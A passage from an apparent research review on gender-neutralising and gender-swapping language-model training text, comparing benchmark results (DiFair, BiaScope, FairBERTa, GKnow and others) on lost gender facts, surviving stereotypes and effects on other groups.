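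|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.02 | 34.05 | 63.91 | 86.44 | 60.82 | 48.85 |
| BERT-large | 64.83 | 44.34 | 58.70 | 84.26 | 61.61 | 58.11 |
| RoBERTa-base | 57.99 | 32.77 | 73.38 | 82.58 | 64.78 | 46.92 |
| ALBERT-large | 43.19 | 26.38 | 90.71 | 93.04 | 58.51 | 41.10 |

Training on swapped text made all four models fairer where gender was unknown and less decisive where it was clear. For BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, the combined score works out as

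before: 2 × 58.02 × 63.91 / (58.02 + 63.91) ≈ 60.8

after: 2 × 34.05 × 86.44 / (34.05 + 86.44) ≈ 48.9.

This fall is large in part because the harmonic mean, for a given average, is lower when the two scores are further apart. An ordinary average would have gone from 61.0 to 60.2, because BERT gained nearly as much on one score as it lost on the other. Whether swapping made BERT worse overall therefore depends on how much weight each kind of sentence gets, though the loss on sentences with a clear gender is large whatever the weighting.

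Much of that loss appears to be a weaker preference between masculine and feminine words, because BERT still usually predicted a gendered word for the gap. Zakizadeh and colleagues found that the share of sentences where its first choice was gendered fell only from 79.98 to 71.14 per cent. Its ten most likely words included a gendered one in 96.75 per cent of sentences, compared with 98.07 per cent before.

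However, neither measure checks whether the model chose the right gender. The accuracy figure counts any gendered word as correct, and the GSS ignores the direction of the gap, so a model that strongly favoured "he gave birth" over "she gave birth" would get a high score. An average gap of 34 could mean that BERT mildly favoured the right gender in every sentence, or that it completely favoured one gender in a third of the sentences and neither in the rest.

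Lower confidence matters because many systems choose words at random in proportion to their probabilities. If BERT always favoured the right gender, and the two words shared all the probability, a gap of 58 would correspond to a split of 79 to 21, and a gap of 34 to a split of 67 to 33. Such a system would then use the wrong gender in about a third of cases instead of a fifth.

The loss also depended on what revealed the gender:

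| What settles the gender | Sentences | GSS, original BERT-base | GSS, swapped BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| History or other context | 220 | 64.13 | 32.17 |
| Another pronoun | 174 | 62.67 | 50.80 |
| A gendered noun, such as "lady" | 182 | 53.82 | 27.17 |
| A person's name | 338 | 54.54 | 31.05 |
| Biology | 70 | 53.97 | 30.85 |

BERT kept most of its ability to match one pronoun to another, presumably because good swapping changes both pronouns together, so "she" still goes with "her". It kept less of its knowledge of biology and history, as expected after training on text in which men give birth and queens are kings. Good swapping also changes "lady" and "her" together, so BERT should still have been able to match them, but its score for gendered nouns fell by half. Neutralising might produce a different pattern, since it removes the pronouns.

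Some of the loss could have come from the extra training rather than the swapped words. Zakizadeh and colleagues trained BERT-base further on a tenth of Wikipedia, with the genders swapped in an added copy. They did not train an otherwise identical version on ordinary Wikipedia text. The closest comparison is a version trained on the same tenth without swapping but with more dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Its GSS fell by only three points, to 55.17, so swapping looks like the main cause, at least for BERT-base.

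Another of their experiments shows how hard it can be to tell whether a lost association was a stereotype. They put dates from different periods into the sentences and found that most models favoured one gender more strongly as the dates got earlier. Swapping largely removed this effect in BERT-large. Removing it is arguably fairer if the sentence is about an unnamed editor, but most journal editors centuries ago were men, so the original model's preference may partly have reflected history.

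### BiaScope: facts about women and men

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing facts. They had GPT-4 write commonsense statements about social groups, for example that mothers give birth, that daughters inherit an X chromosome from each parent and that women tend to live longer than men. They then asked students to check each statement. Their benchmark, BiaScope, includes a Retention Score, the percentage of these statements on which the altered model gives the same answer as the original.

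After training on swapped text, BERT had a Retention Score of 75.00. Chen and colleagues measured bias with StereoSet, in which a model chooses between a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an irrelevant way to complete a sentence. In an invented example, "My sister is very" might continue with "gentle", "tough" or "Tuesday". The bias score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical option to the anti-stereotypical one, and 50 is ideal. BERT's score improved only slightly, from 60.28 to 59.61. GPT-2 had a Retention Score of 67.86, meaning that swapping changed nearly a third of its answers, and its bias score worsened slightly, from 62.65 to 64.02.

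This seems to contradict DiFair, where swapping made BERT much fairer. One explanation is that the StereoSet score depends only on which option is more probable, not on the size of the gap. If swapping shrinks a preference for the stereotype from 80–20 to 55–45, the StereoSet score stays the same but DiFair's GNS rises.

The Retention Score measures agreement with the original model, not accuracy. The original BERT scores 100 by definition, even on facts it gets wrong. If swapping corrected one of its mistakes, the new answer would count as a loss. A score of 75 therefore means that a quarter of the answers changed, and the share of correct answers that became wrong is probably somewhat lower. Chen, Li and colleagues published the same figures under the name "Differentiation Score" in an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge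 Editing* (2024).

The set of facts also seems to be very small. Chen and colleagues say how many biases their benchmark covers but not how many facts. Nearly all of BERT's scores for gender are multiples of 1/48, which suggests about 48 facts, and most of GPT-2's are multiples of 1/28. If BERT gave the same answer to 36 questions out of 48, the true rate for facts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 85 per cent. Chen and colleagues report a margin of about one point, but it covers only the variation between three training runs.

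Extra training may also explain more of the loss here than in DiFair. The version of BERT with more dropout, which changes no words, had a Retention Score of 87.50, so about half of the loss seen with swapping could have happened without it. GPT-2 scored 71.00 with dropout, hardly better than its 67.86 with swapping. The comparison is imperfect, because dropout affects a model in its own way, but it suggests that swapped words are not the only reason the answers changed. Chen and colleagues' own method, which edits individual biases inside the model, kept 95.83 per cent of BERT's answers.

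### FairBERTa and the limits of general language tests

Chen and colleagues also tested the swapped BERT on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, and its average score fell from 79.24 to 62.77. This drop is weak evidence that altered text damages a model, because the version with more dropout fell almost as far, to 63.50, and the two had exactly the same score on four of the nine tasks. On judging whether a sentence is grammatical, both scored 2.07, where guessing would score about 0. Two different methods are unlikely to do identical damage, so the training for those tasks probably failed in both cases.

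FairBERTa, which Qian and colleagues pre-trained on text with altered references to gender, race and age, is better evidence on this point. It averaged slightly higher across six GLUE tasks than RoBERTa, its counterpart trained on ordinary text, and the two models were close on every task. FairBERTa scored between 0.21 and 1.40 points higher on four tasks, and 0.50 and 0.35 points lower on the other two. Versions trained on a tenth as much text were also nearly level, with averages of 83.32 and 83.26. Altering the text apparently doesn't have to harm a model's general ability with language.

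GLUE would probably not reveal lost facts about gender, though, because its tasks seldom depend on them. Researchers also fine-tuned FairBERTa on unaltered examples from each task before testing it, which gave it a chance to relearn how "he" and "she" are usually used.

Qian and colleagues' bias measures show more fully what changed. HolisticBias inserts descriptions of people into template sentences and measures the percentage of description pairs for which the model's probabilities differ significantly. A lower percentage is better, while the ideal CrowS-Pairs score is still 50.

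| Measure | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, HolisticBias | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| Gender, CrowS-Pairs | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Race, HolisticBias | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Race, CrowS-Pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| Age, HolisticBias | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Age, CrowS-Pairs | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |

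Gender bias fell in all four comparisons. The results for race were weaker, and with the larger text, FairBERTa scored as more racially biased than RoBERTa on CrowS-Pairs. The results for age were the least predictable. With the smaller text, the CrowS-Pairs score went from almost ideal to 63.2, while HolisticBias improved. With the larger text, CrowS-Pairs improved and HolisticBias worsened. Qian and colleagues suggest that age is harder to rewrite because people express it in so many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago". They also note that CrowS-Pairs contains faulty examples.

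The benefit for gender on HolisticBias was smaller with more training text. The score fell by 45 per cent with 16 gigabytes but by only 12 per cent with 160. The method may work less well at scale, but the 160-gigabyte comparison is less controlled because another team had already trained that RoBERTa model, whereas Qian and colleagues trained the other three models themselves.

### Why facts and stereotypes are hard to separate

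A model might in principle lose the link between "nurse" and "she" but keep the link between "woman" and "she". Veloso and Schütze looked inside two trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B, to investigate why this is difficult. Their benchmark, GKnow, has prompts about factual gender, such as "The woman is nice, isn't", and matching prompts about stereotypical gender, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't".

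For each kind of prompt, they searched for the circuit, or set of connected parts of the network, that produces the answer. They looked for the smallest circuit that could reproduce at least 80 per cent of the model's behaviour on its own. Then they tested each circuit on the other kinds of prompt. In Llama, the circuit that inferred gender from stereotyped words such as "nurse" was as good as the whole model at inferring gender from pronouns. Circuits for factual prompts also reproduced most of the model's behaviour on stereotyped ones.

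The overlap extends to individual neurons, the smallest units of the network. One neuron in Olmo pushes the output towards words such as "spokesman" and "handsome" or towards "she", "her" and "woman", depending on the sign of its activation. Veloso and Schütze found that it was active when the model chose a pronoun for a woman, a person with a female name or a person in a stereotyped occupation.

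They then switched off the 50 neurons in Llama that contributed most to stereotyped answers. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.66 to 47.03 per cent, but the probability of the correct answer on factual prompts also fell, from 91.49 to 79.86 per cent. Llama had ranked the right gender first on every factual prompt, but now it ranked the wrong gender first on 5.49 per cent of them and a neutral word first on another 4.95 per cent. The stereotypes weakened more than the facts, so the two are at least partly separable. Switching off only ten neurons harmed the facts less but also barely weakened the stereotypes.

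A developer who relied only on StereoSet, an ordinary bias test, would not have known that the model had started to get factual gender wrong. The probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 65.26 to 62.60 per cent, which looks like a slight improvement.

The overlap is not surprising, because a model learns facts and habits of usage in the same way. "She" often follows "woman" and fairly often follows "nurse", and a single mechanism can handle both patterns. Altering the training text indiscriminately also weakens both, which may be why swapping lowered DiFair's scores for stated gender.

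Still, Veloso and Schütze edited finished models rather than training text. They found shared mechanisms within each of two models trained on ordinary text. A model trained on text that kept "she" after "woman" but not after "nurse" might develop more separate mechanisms.

### What remains untested in large models

None of these researchers trained a large language model on neutralised text and then tested its knowledge of men and women. The largest model that Bartl and Leavy fine-tuned had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most of the evidence on lost gender information comes from BERT-base, which has 110 million. The models in the GKnow study have seven or eight billion, but the researchers did not retrain them.

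The effects could be smaller in a larger model, which reads many more documents and so has more chances to learn a person's gender from a name, a title or a sentence that the rewriter missed. In DiFair, larger models were generally better at recognising stated gender to begin with, and BERT-large lost somewhat less from swapping than BERT-base. But size might also make neutralising less effective against bias, because a larger model can pick up subtler clues. PHI-1.5, the newest of Bartl and Leavy's three models, was the only one whose RedditBias score got worse both after one pass and after three.

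The existing tests would need some adaptation. DiFair suits models like BERT, which use the words on both sides of a gap, but most current models predict each word only from those before it. Veloso and Schütze could therefore use only sentences in which the missing word came last, which left 49 of the 984 sentences that settle the gender and 63 of the 1,522 that don't.

*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a recipe that could be used to run the missing experiment, in which researchers change selected pre-training documents and measure how the model's behaviour changes. One of its studies swaps pronouns in documents that mention particular professions and tests the effect on coreference. A separate study applies the recipe to multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge. The missing experiment would combine the two by neutralising the pronouns in documents about particular people and then asking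 the model about those people. The standard knowledge tests would not be enough, because few of their questions depend on anyone's gender.

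## Where the bias goes after the words are changed

Neutralising gendered words can remove facts and still leave stereotypes in place. A model can infer gender from words that the rewriter left alone, or treat the neutral words themselves as male. Women may also become rarer in its output, and its bias against other groups may grow. Researchers have found signs of all four effects, though mostly in experiments that did not neutralise any text.

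### Clues that survive the rewriting

De-Arteaga and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence, which named the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They measured bias as the difference between the percentages of women and men in an occupation whom a classifier identified correctly. With gendered words left in, the simplest classifier identified 71 per cent of male surgeons but 54.5 per cent of female ones. Women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6 per cent of those the classifier identified.

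Recognition was worst for women in occupations with few women, and for men in occupations with few men. The table shows the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the gap in recognition between women and men. It would be 0 if the two were unrelated.

| Type of classifier | Correlation, original text | Correlation, scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Notes which words occur | 0.85 | 0.74 |
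| Averages the words' embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network that reads words in order | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Scrubbing reduced the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged, but some occupations still had very large gaps. Two classifiers could also still predict gender from the scrubbed text. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, they were right 65.5 and 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

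The most informative clues were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". This is the experiment's main weakness as evidence about neutralising, because a thorough neutraliser would change all five. It would still leave many weaker clues. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted how strongly each word in the vocabulary correlated with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

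De-Arteaga and colleagues also gave ordinary biographies to the neural network they had trained on scrubbed ones. This network paid much more attention to "she" than the one trained with pronouns did, although "she" had not appeared in its training biographies. They attribute this to the network's word embeddings, which came from ordinary web text and already contained information about "she". Fine-tuning an existing model on neutral text might similarly leave it sensitive to the pronouns users type.

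*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) helps explain why clues survive. It examines two sets of word embeddings that other researchers had designed to contain less gender bias. One is the edited set by Bolukbasi and colleagues. The other, GN-GloVe, was trained to concentrate gender in one number per word, which users can then drop. Both methods define a word's bias by whether it is closer to "he" or "she". After such treatment, "nurse" may be no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

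To test this, Gonen and Goldberg left out words like "mother" and took the 500 words that had originally leaned most male and the 500 that had leaned most female. A program sorted these into two clusters without any information about gender. In another test, they trained a classifier on the original leanings of 1,000 words and used it to predict those of 4,000 others.

| Test | Bolukbasi and colleagues, before | After | GN-GloVe, ordinary version | Debiased version |
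|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts the original lean | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Gonen and Goldberg argue that such links between words can do more harm than a word's link to "he" or "she". A program that sorts job applications could learn to prefer some "male" words because they resemble other "male" words, without using any pronouns.

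Their test words were the easiest to separate, and the two methods changed embeddings rather than text. But the result seems to carry over to neutralised text, since Bartl and Leavy's classifier was still 96 per cent accurate on embeddings trained without "he" or "she".

### Neutral words that lean male

Replacing "fireman" with "firefighter" does little for women if a model still associates "firefighter" with men. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested whether general words for people have a similar bias towards men. They used existing word embeddings trained on web pages containing more than 630 billion words, and compared 30 words for people, such as "person" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women.

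The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women. The average difference in cosine similarity was only 0.017, but it was fairly consistent, with an effect size of 0.465. For comparison, Bailey and colleagues cite an effect size of 1.24 for the stereotype that links men with science and women with the arts. They found smaller effects in the same direction for 538 words that describe character (0.286) and 252 verbs for things people do (0.264).

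In the web text, words for women were also closer to traits that raters considered typical of women, such as "sympathetic", than to those considered typical of men, such as "outspoken". Words for men were about equally close to both, so the text associated men with human traits in general and women with a narrower set.

The lean remained when Bailey and colleagues removed from their list words such as "he" and "man", which writers use for people in general. The words for men also did not occur significantly more often than the words for women. Neutralising would correct the generic use of masculine words, but that may not be enough to remove the lean, whatever its cause.

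Neutralising could even strengthen this bias. In text with PaLM's ratio of pronouns, about 85 per cent of the new "they"s would come from sentences about men, so a model might associate "they" with men whenever a name or a missed pronoun showed that the person was a man. But "they" would also replace "she", which could make it more balanced than before. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, because Bailey and colleagues studied only ordinary text. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) notes that few studies have explored how large language models process gender-inclusive language.

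The usual tests can miss shifted bias. The Word Embedding Association Test only compares two groups of words with each other, so its statistic would not change if neutralising made mathematics words and arts words more closely associated with men by the same amount.

A male default can cause errors in translation. Bailey and colleagues cite the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure", which a program translated into Spanish with a male doctor and a female nurse. The translation was wrong because "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. If a rewriter had changed "her" to "them", the sentence would no longer have shown the doctor's gender.

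### Stories without women

A model that often avoids gender may still choose men when it does specify a gender. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six language models continue a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. The animal was one of seven kinds, from bears to mice, and the prompt did not reveal its gender. They collected 23,800 stories and classified each by the pronouns used for the animal.

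The character was feminine in 2.2 per cent of the stories and masculine in 40.6 per cent. The other 57.2 per cent used a neutral pronoun or just repeated the animal's name. In an earlier survey, where 1,327 people completed nearly the same story, 13.4 per cent of the characters were feminine. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Writer | Neutral or name only | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share of gendered characters |
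|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

Finkley and colleagues calculate that the models were six times less likely than people to write a feminine character. However, the survey of people used only the river story, where the models wrote slightly more feminine characters (2.8 per cent) than they did overall. For that story alone, the difference is nearer five times. The models also wrote fewer masculine characters in it than people did, 31.6 per cent compared with 39.8. Their extra neutral characters therefore replaced about four fifths of the feminine characters but only a fifth of the masculine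 ones.

The comparison between models gives little support to Finkley and colleagues' argument that relying on neutral language can erase women. (They would prefer models to distribute genders more evenly.) If neutral wording displaced women, the most neutral models should have the fewest feminine characters. Mistral fits this pattern, but OLMo 3, the most neutral model, had the second-highest share of feminine characters, and GPT-5.1, the least neutral, had one of the lowest.

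Finkley and colleagues did not compare models trained on neutral and ordinary text, so their study does not show that neutralised training data caused the shortage of women. They suspect that developers encourage neutral wording in later training, but cannot rule out differences in the pre-training data. The models' neutral wording also differs from that of a rewritten text. The models almost always wrote "it", which English speakers use for animals anyway, and used "they" for a single animal in only two stories.

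Neutralising could still make women scarce in training text. Suppose a collection contains 550 sentences with "he" and 100 with "she", and a rewriter neutralises 95 per cent of each. About 28 masculine sentences and five feminine ones remain. The ratio is unchanged, but five sentences are too few to show women in many roles. Rewriters also make more errors in feminine sentences, so some of those five may be garbled.

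### Effects on other groups

Reducing one bias can make another worse. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four methods of reducing bias on ten already trained models with one to seven billion parameters. Two of the methods subtract a pattern associated with the bias from the model's internal activity while it runs. Another edits some of the model's parameters, and the last adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes. In 160 experiments, they aimed each method at gender, race, religion and profession in turn, and measured all four biases every time.

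The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6 per cent of the experiments, but 31.5 per cent of the 480 measurements of other biases became significantly worse. When the target was race, for example, the score for professions fell by an average of 3.20 points out of 100.

But a worse score doesn't have to mean more bias. Chand and colleagues used StereoSet, and their score combines two of its measures:

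score = *L* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*) / 50.

*S* is StereoSet's bias score, ideally 50, and *L* is the percentage of cases in which the model rates a sensible sentence as more likely than an irrelevant one. If *S* stays at 60 while *L* falls from 90 to 85, the combined score drops from 72 to 68, even though the model is no more biased and has only become worse at language. This may explain some of the damage that Chand and colleagues report, since *L* fell in seven of the ten models.

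The methods were also weak. Only the method that edits parameters reduced the targeted kind of stereotyping in more than half of its experiments. The religion test had just 78 examples, so one changed answer moves *S* by 1.3 points.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, tested a method that did reduce the bias it targeted. They trained three models on 3,847 questions from the gender part of BBQ, a multiple-choice test of bias. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. Half of BBQ's questions give too little information to choose between two people, so the correct answer is "unknown", while the other half give enough to make the answer clear.

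After training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 89.38 per cent of new unclear questions about gender correctly, compared with 69.58 per cent before. But all three models got worse at unclear questions about physical appearance:

| Model | Unclear questions, before | Unclear questions, after | Clear questions, before | Clear questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.77% | 77.75% | 47.33% | 72.46% |
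| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.60% | 43.26% | 67.95% | 88.20% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.07% | 85.66% | 66.88% | 75.63% |

These losses don't show in the average over both kinds of question, which rose for every model and every group. Llama's score on unclear questions also fell by 5.63 points for sexual orientation and 3.98 for disability, but rose by 11.55 for race.

One possible explanation is that the models became more likely to name a person, which would raise accuracy when the text makes the answer clear and lower it when the text doesn't. In unclear cases, naming either person counts as an error, so accuracy alone can't show whether the wrong answers followed stereotypes. Paraschou and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained and tested on the same benchmark, which makes it hard to separate what the models learned about fairness from what they learned about the question format.

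Both teams changed models rather than neutralising text. The closest evidence from altered text is FairBERTa's mixed scores for race and age, but that model was trained on text in which references to race and age had been changed.

Still, neutralising text could affect other groups, because many sentences are about more than one characteristic. A rewriter would turn "Black women face longer waits for treatment" into "Black people face longer waits for treatment", which removes gender and makes a broader claim about race than the writer did. If this happened often, a model might learn weaker associations with gender and stronger ones with race.

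### Asymmetries in the other direction

Attempts to correct a bias can also go too far for one gender and not far enough for the other. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, wrote pairs of sentences in the style of a schoolchild, one with a feminine stereotype and the other with a masculine stereotype. They asked three OpenAI models to imagine the writer of each sentence ten times. Their index is the average distance between the stereotypical answer and the model's answer, where a girl counts as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary child as 0.5. It is 0 if the model always follows the stereotype and 1 if it always gives the opposite gender.

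| Model | Index, feminine sentences | Index, masculine sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.050 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.250 |

The models often generated girls who play football but hardly ever boys who do ballet. In one case GPT-3.5 also contradicted a stated fact. When a child wrote about drawing themselves as a boy, it chose a female writer nine times out of ten and mentioned diversity as a reason in five of those cases.

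Fulgu and Capraro infer that the models had learned to put girls into "male" roles but not boys into "female" ones. Their index can't establish this, because a model that tends to choose girls regardless of the sentence would produce the same pattern. Sentences with no gender cue would have revealed such a tendency, but the experiment had none.

The study found a larger asymmetry in GPT-4's answers to moral questions. Asked whether a woman may use violence against a man to prevent a nuclear explosion, GPT-4 gave an average answer of 6.40 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). With the genders reversed, the average was 1.75. Yet when asked to rank wrongs such as harassment and torture, it did not distinguish between male and female victims. Asking directly about fairness would therefore not have revealed the bias.

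Fulgu and Capraro suspect the later stages of training, partly because the models mentioned diversity, but they did not test any model before those stages. Gadhia and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3 from before and after those stages, and found that each later stage raised the odds of a female character. Neither result suggests that neutralised text is a cause.

It is not obvious why a rewriter that treats "he" and "she" alike would produce such an asymmetry, but one that changes only job titles might. Many titles for "male" jobs end in "-man", so the program would change "fireman" and "policeman". "Nurse" and "secretary" have no such ending, so sentences about them would keep every "she". A model trained on the result could learn that anyone may be a firefighter but still associate nurses with women. Measuring stereotypes about men and women separately would reveal this, but a single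 average might not.

### Is the remaining bias smaller?

Supporters of neutralising can accept much of this evidence and reply that a smaller bias is still an improvement. De-Arteaga and colleagues' results support this, since scrubbing narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy.

Some of the figures that critics cite are also poor measures of the size of a bias. If scrubbing had halved the gap in every occupation, the correlation between the gaps and the share of women would have stayed the same. Similarly, Gonen and Goldberg's classifier can separate "male" words from "female" ones even if the differences are small, as long as they are consistent. Both results show that a pattern survived, but not how much harm it would do.

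However, a small gap can grow if people use a system repeatedly. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of selection, with only the people recognised in one round going on to the next. With the original recognition rates for surgeons, women's share would fall from 14.6 per cent to 11.6 after one round and to about 9 after two. A narrower gap would slow this decline but not stop it.

To find out whether neutralising reduces bias overall, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on the original and the neutral text, several times each because results vary between training runs. They would then compare the models' decisions about the same people, using ordinary text as input. Training another model on text with the same number of changes, but to words unrelated to gender, would show how much of any difference came from rewriting in general.

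Results should be in units that can be added up, such as the number of qualified people a system wrongly rejects. Suppose a recruitment system screens 1,000 qualified women and 2,000 qualified people over 50, with no overlap between the groups. With the original text, its rejection rate is 16 percentage points higher for the women than for comparable men, and it treats age groups equally. With neutral text, the gap for women falls to 10 points, but a 4-point gap opens for older applicants. The system now wrongly rejects 60 fewer women and 80 more older people, so the total has risen even though the new gap is smaller than the old one. With only 1,000 older applicants, 40 more of them would be wrongly rejected and the total would have fallen.

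## Designs that remove less information

Developers can try to reduce stereotypes without neutralising a whole text. They can rewrite only some of the gendered words, add altered copies alongside the originals, filter out bad rewrites, or leave the text unchanged and edit the trained model.

### Selective rewriting

Bartl and Leavy suggest that a rewriter could change pronouns only where they are generic, or change only a percentage of them.

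Changing only generic pronouns would preserve the facts, because a generic "he" doesn't indicate anyone's gender. But a program would have to recognise which pronouns are generic, and even people find this hard. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) gives the example "A judge must certify that he has familiarized himself with", where "he" could mean one man or any judge. The researchers told annotators not to mark people as male just because of nouns like "actor", but gave no special guidance on pronouns.

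Little labelled data exists for training such a program. *Gender Bias in Text* (2022) describes a search for sentences in which a pronoun refers to an occupation rather than a particular person. The search found 700 candidates for people to label, but a sentence on its own did not always make clear which the pronoun referred to. French nouns can be ambiguous in the same way. *GeNRe* explains that the masculine is the default gender for people, so "l'enseignant" can mean any teacher or one male teacher.

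Even with an accurate classifier, a rewriter would make many wrong changes if generic uses are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 uses of "he" are generic, and the classifier recognises 90 per cent of these but mislabels 5 per cent of the other 900 as generic. The rewriter would change 90 generic pronouns and 45 that refer to particular men, so a third of its changes would remove real information. It would also leave 855 references to particular men unchanged, along with any stereotypes they support.

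Neutralising a random share of the documents needs no classifier. If a program neutralises each document with probability *p*, it neutralises all *n* documents about a person with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.5, that is one in two for one document, one in 32 for five and about one in a million for twenty. The method is therefore fairly safe for famous people but risky for obscure ones.

Another option is to rewrite very few sentences. Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, looked for sentences in which BERT gave one gendered word a much higher probability than its opposite, such as "she" rather than "he". They rewrote 10 to 100 of these and fine-tuned BERT on them. One version of the rewrites used neutral words, and another used phrases such as "he or she". The table shows the results with Wikipedia text. The ideal bias score is 50, and the language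 score is StereoSet's percentage of sensible choices.

| Version of BERT | StereoSet bias | CrowS-Pairs bias | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.28 | 57.25 | 84.17 |
| Neutral words, 10 examples | 60.34 | 55.54 | 83.96 |
| Neutral words, 100 examples | 60.81 | 56.49 | 83.59 |
| "He or she" phrases, 10 examples | 59.44 | 54.58 | 80.31 |
| "He or she" phrases, 100 examples | 58.04 | 54.46 | 78.68 |

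Neutral words had little effect. The phrases reduced bias more but made BERT worse at language, probably because they produced odd sentences.

A large difference in confidence is also a poor sign of a stereotype. BERT should strongly prefer "she" in "She needs to see a gynecologist", which Thakur and colleagues give as an example of a special case their method can't recognise. Choosing the sentences with the largest differences could therefore select those in which gender is a fact rather than a stereotype. A person can check every example when there are only ten. The researchers warn against using their phrase substitution on a whole dataset.

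### Adding copies or replacing the originals

A developer can also keep every original document and add an altered copy of each. Suppose that 100 documents each correctly refer to a particular surgeon as "she" once. The table shows which pronouns the training text would contain under each design.

| Design | "She" (true) | "They" (neutral) | "He" (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | 100 | 0 | 0 |
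| Neutralise everything | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Neutralise each document with probability 0.5 | about 50 | about 50 | 0 |
| Add a neutral copy | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Swap each document with probability 0.5 | about 50 | 0 | about 50 |
| Add a swapped copy | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Adding a gender-swapped copy of the text keeps every true statement about a person's gender but contradicts each one, so the pronouns no longer indicate whether a particular surgeon is a woman. Adding a gender-neutral copy instead avoids these contradictions and leaves every gendered pronoun in the text correct.

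However, neutral copies reduce stereotypes less than swapped copies do. Suppose a text refers to engineers as "he" 85 times and as "she" 15 times. Adding neutral copies gives 100 uses of "they" but leaves the other counts unchanged. A model trained on the result would use "he" less often overall, but when it chose between "he" and "she", it would favour "he" as strongly as before. Adding swapped copies instead would give 100 uses each of "he" and "she", but a model could then no longer learn a particular engineer's gender from the text.

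Hall Maudslay and colleagues prefer changing the original documents to adding altered copies. Their method gives each document a 50 per cent chance of having its genders swapped, and any swap applies to the whole document so that its pronouns still agree. They object that adding copies makes the text statistically unnatural, because nearly every word occurs an even number of times, hardly any word occurs exactly once, and the vocabulary is too small for the length of the text. Adding gender-neutral copies would cause much the same repetition.

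In the tests of stereotypical associations, replacing scored better than copying in 80 per cent of comparisons, excluding one test where the methods were indistinguishable. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. Replacing also made training quicker, because the text was half as long.

With both forms of swapping, error rates on the family analogies were slightly lower than with unaltered text. But this test could not reveal lost facts about people, because swapping "boy" with "girl" and "nephew" with "niece" preserves the relationship between the words even when the document now gives everyone the wrong gender.

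Copies can contain errors too. Lu and colleagues specify that generated sentences must remain grammatical and meaningful. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports a check of 500 swapped sentences, of which 22 (4.4 per cent) were incorrect. Most of these had mismatched names and pronouns, such as a baseball pitcher called Onelki Garcia who became "she". The figure probably leaves out many sentences that were fluent but false, since swapping makes almost any gendered statement about a real person untrue.

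### Adding a few sentences with singular "they"

A small number of neutral copies can be enough if the aim is narrow. In *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*, Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023) wanted grammar-correction programs to stop treating singular "they" as a mistake. Such programs may change "I asked Alex their phone number" to "his phone number", or "They are a linguist" to "They are linguists".

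The researchers suspected that the programs had seen too few examples of singular "they". Replacing every "he" and "she" might not help, because readers could take many of the new pronouns as plural. Their rewriting program therefore used coreference information and replaced "he" or "she" only if it found a singular noun for the same person. It then corrected the verbs and wrote "themself" rather than "themselves". It left nouns like "fireman" alone, because sentences that combine a gendered noun with "they" are rare and the programs handled them badly.

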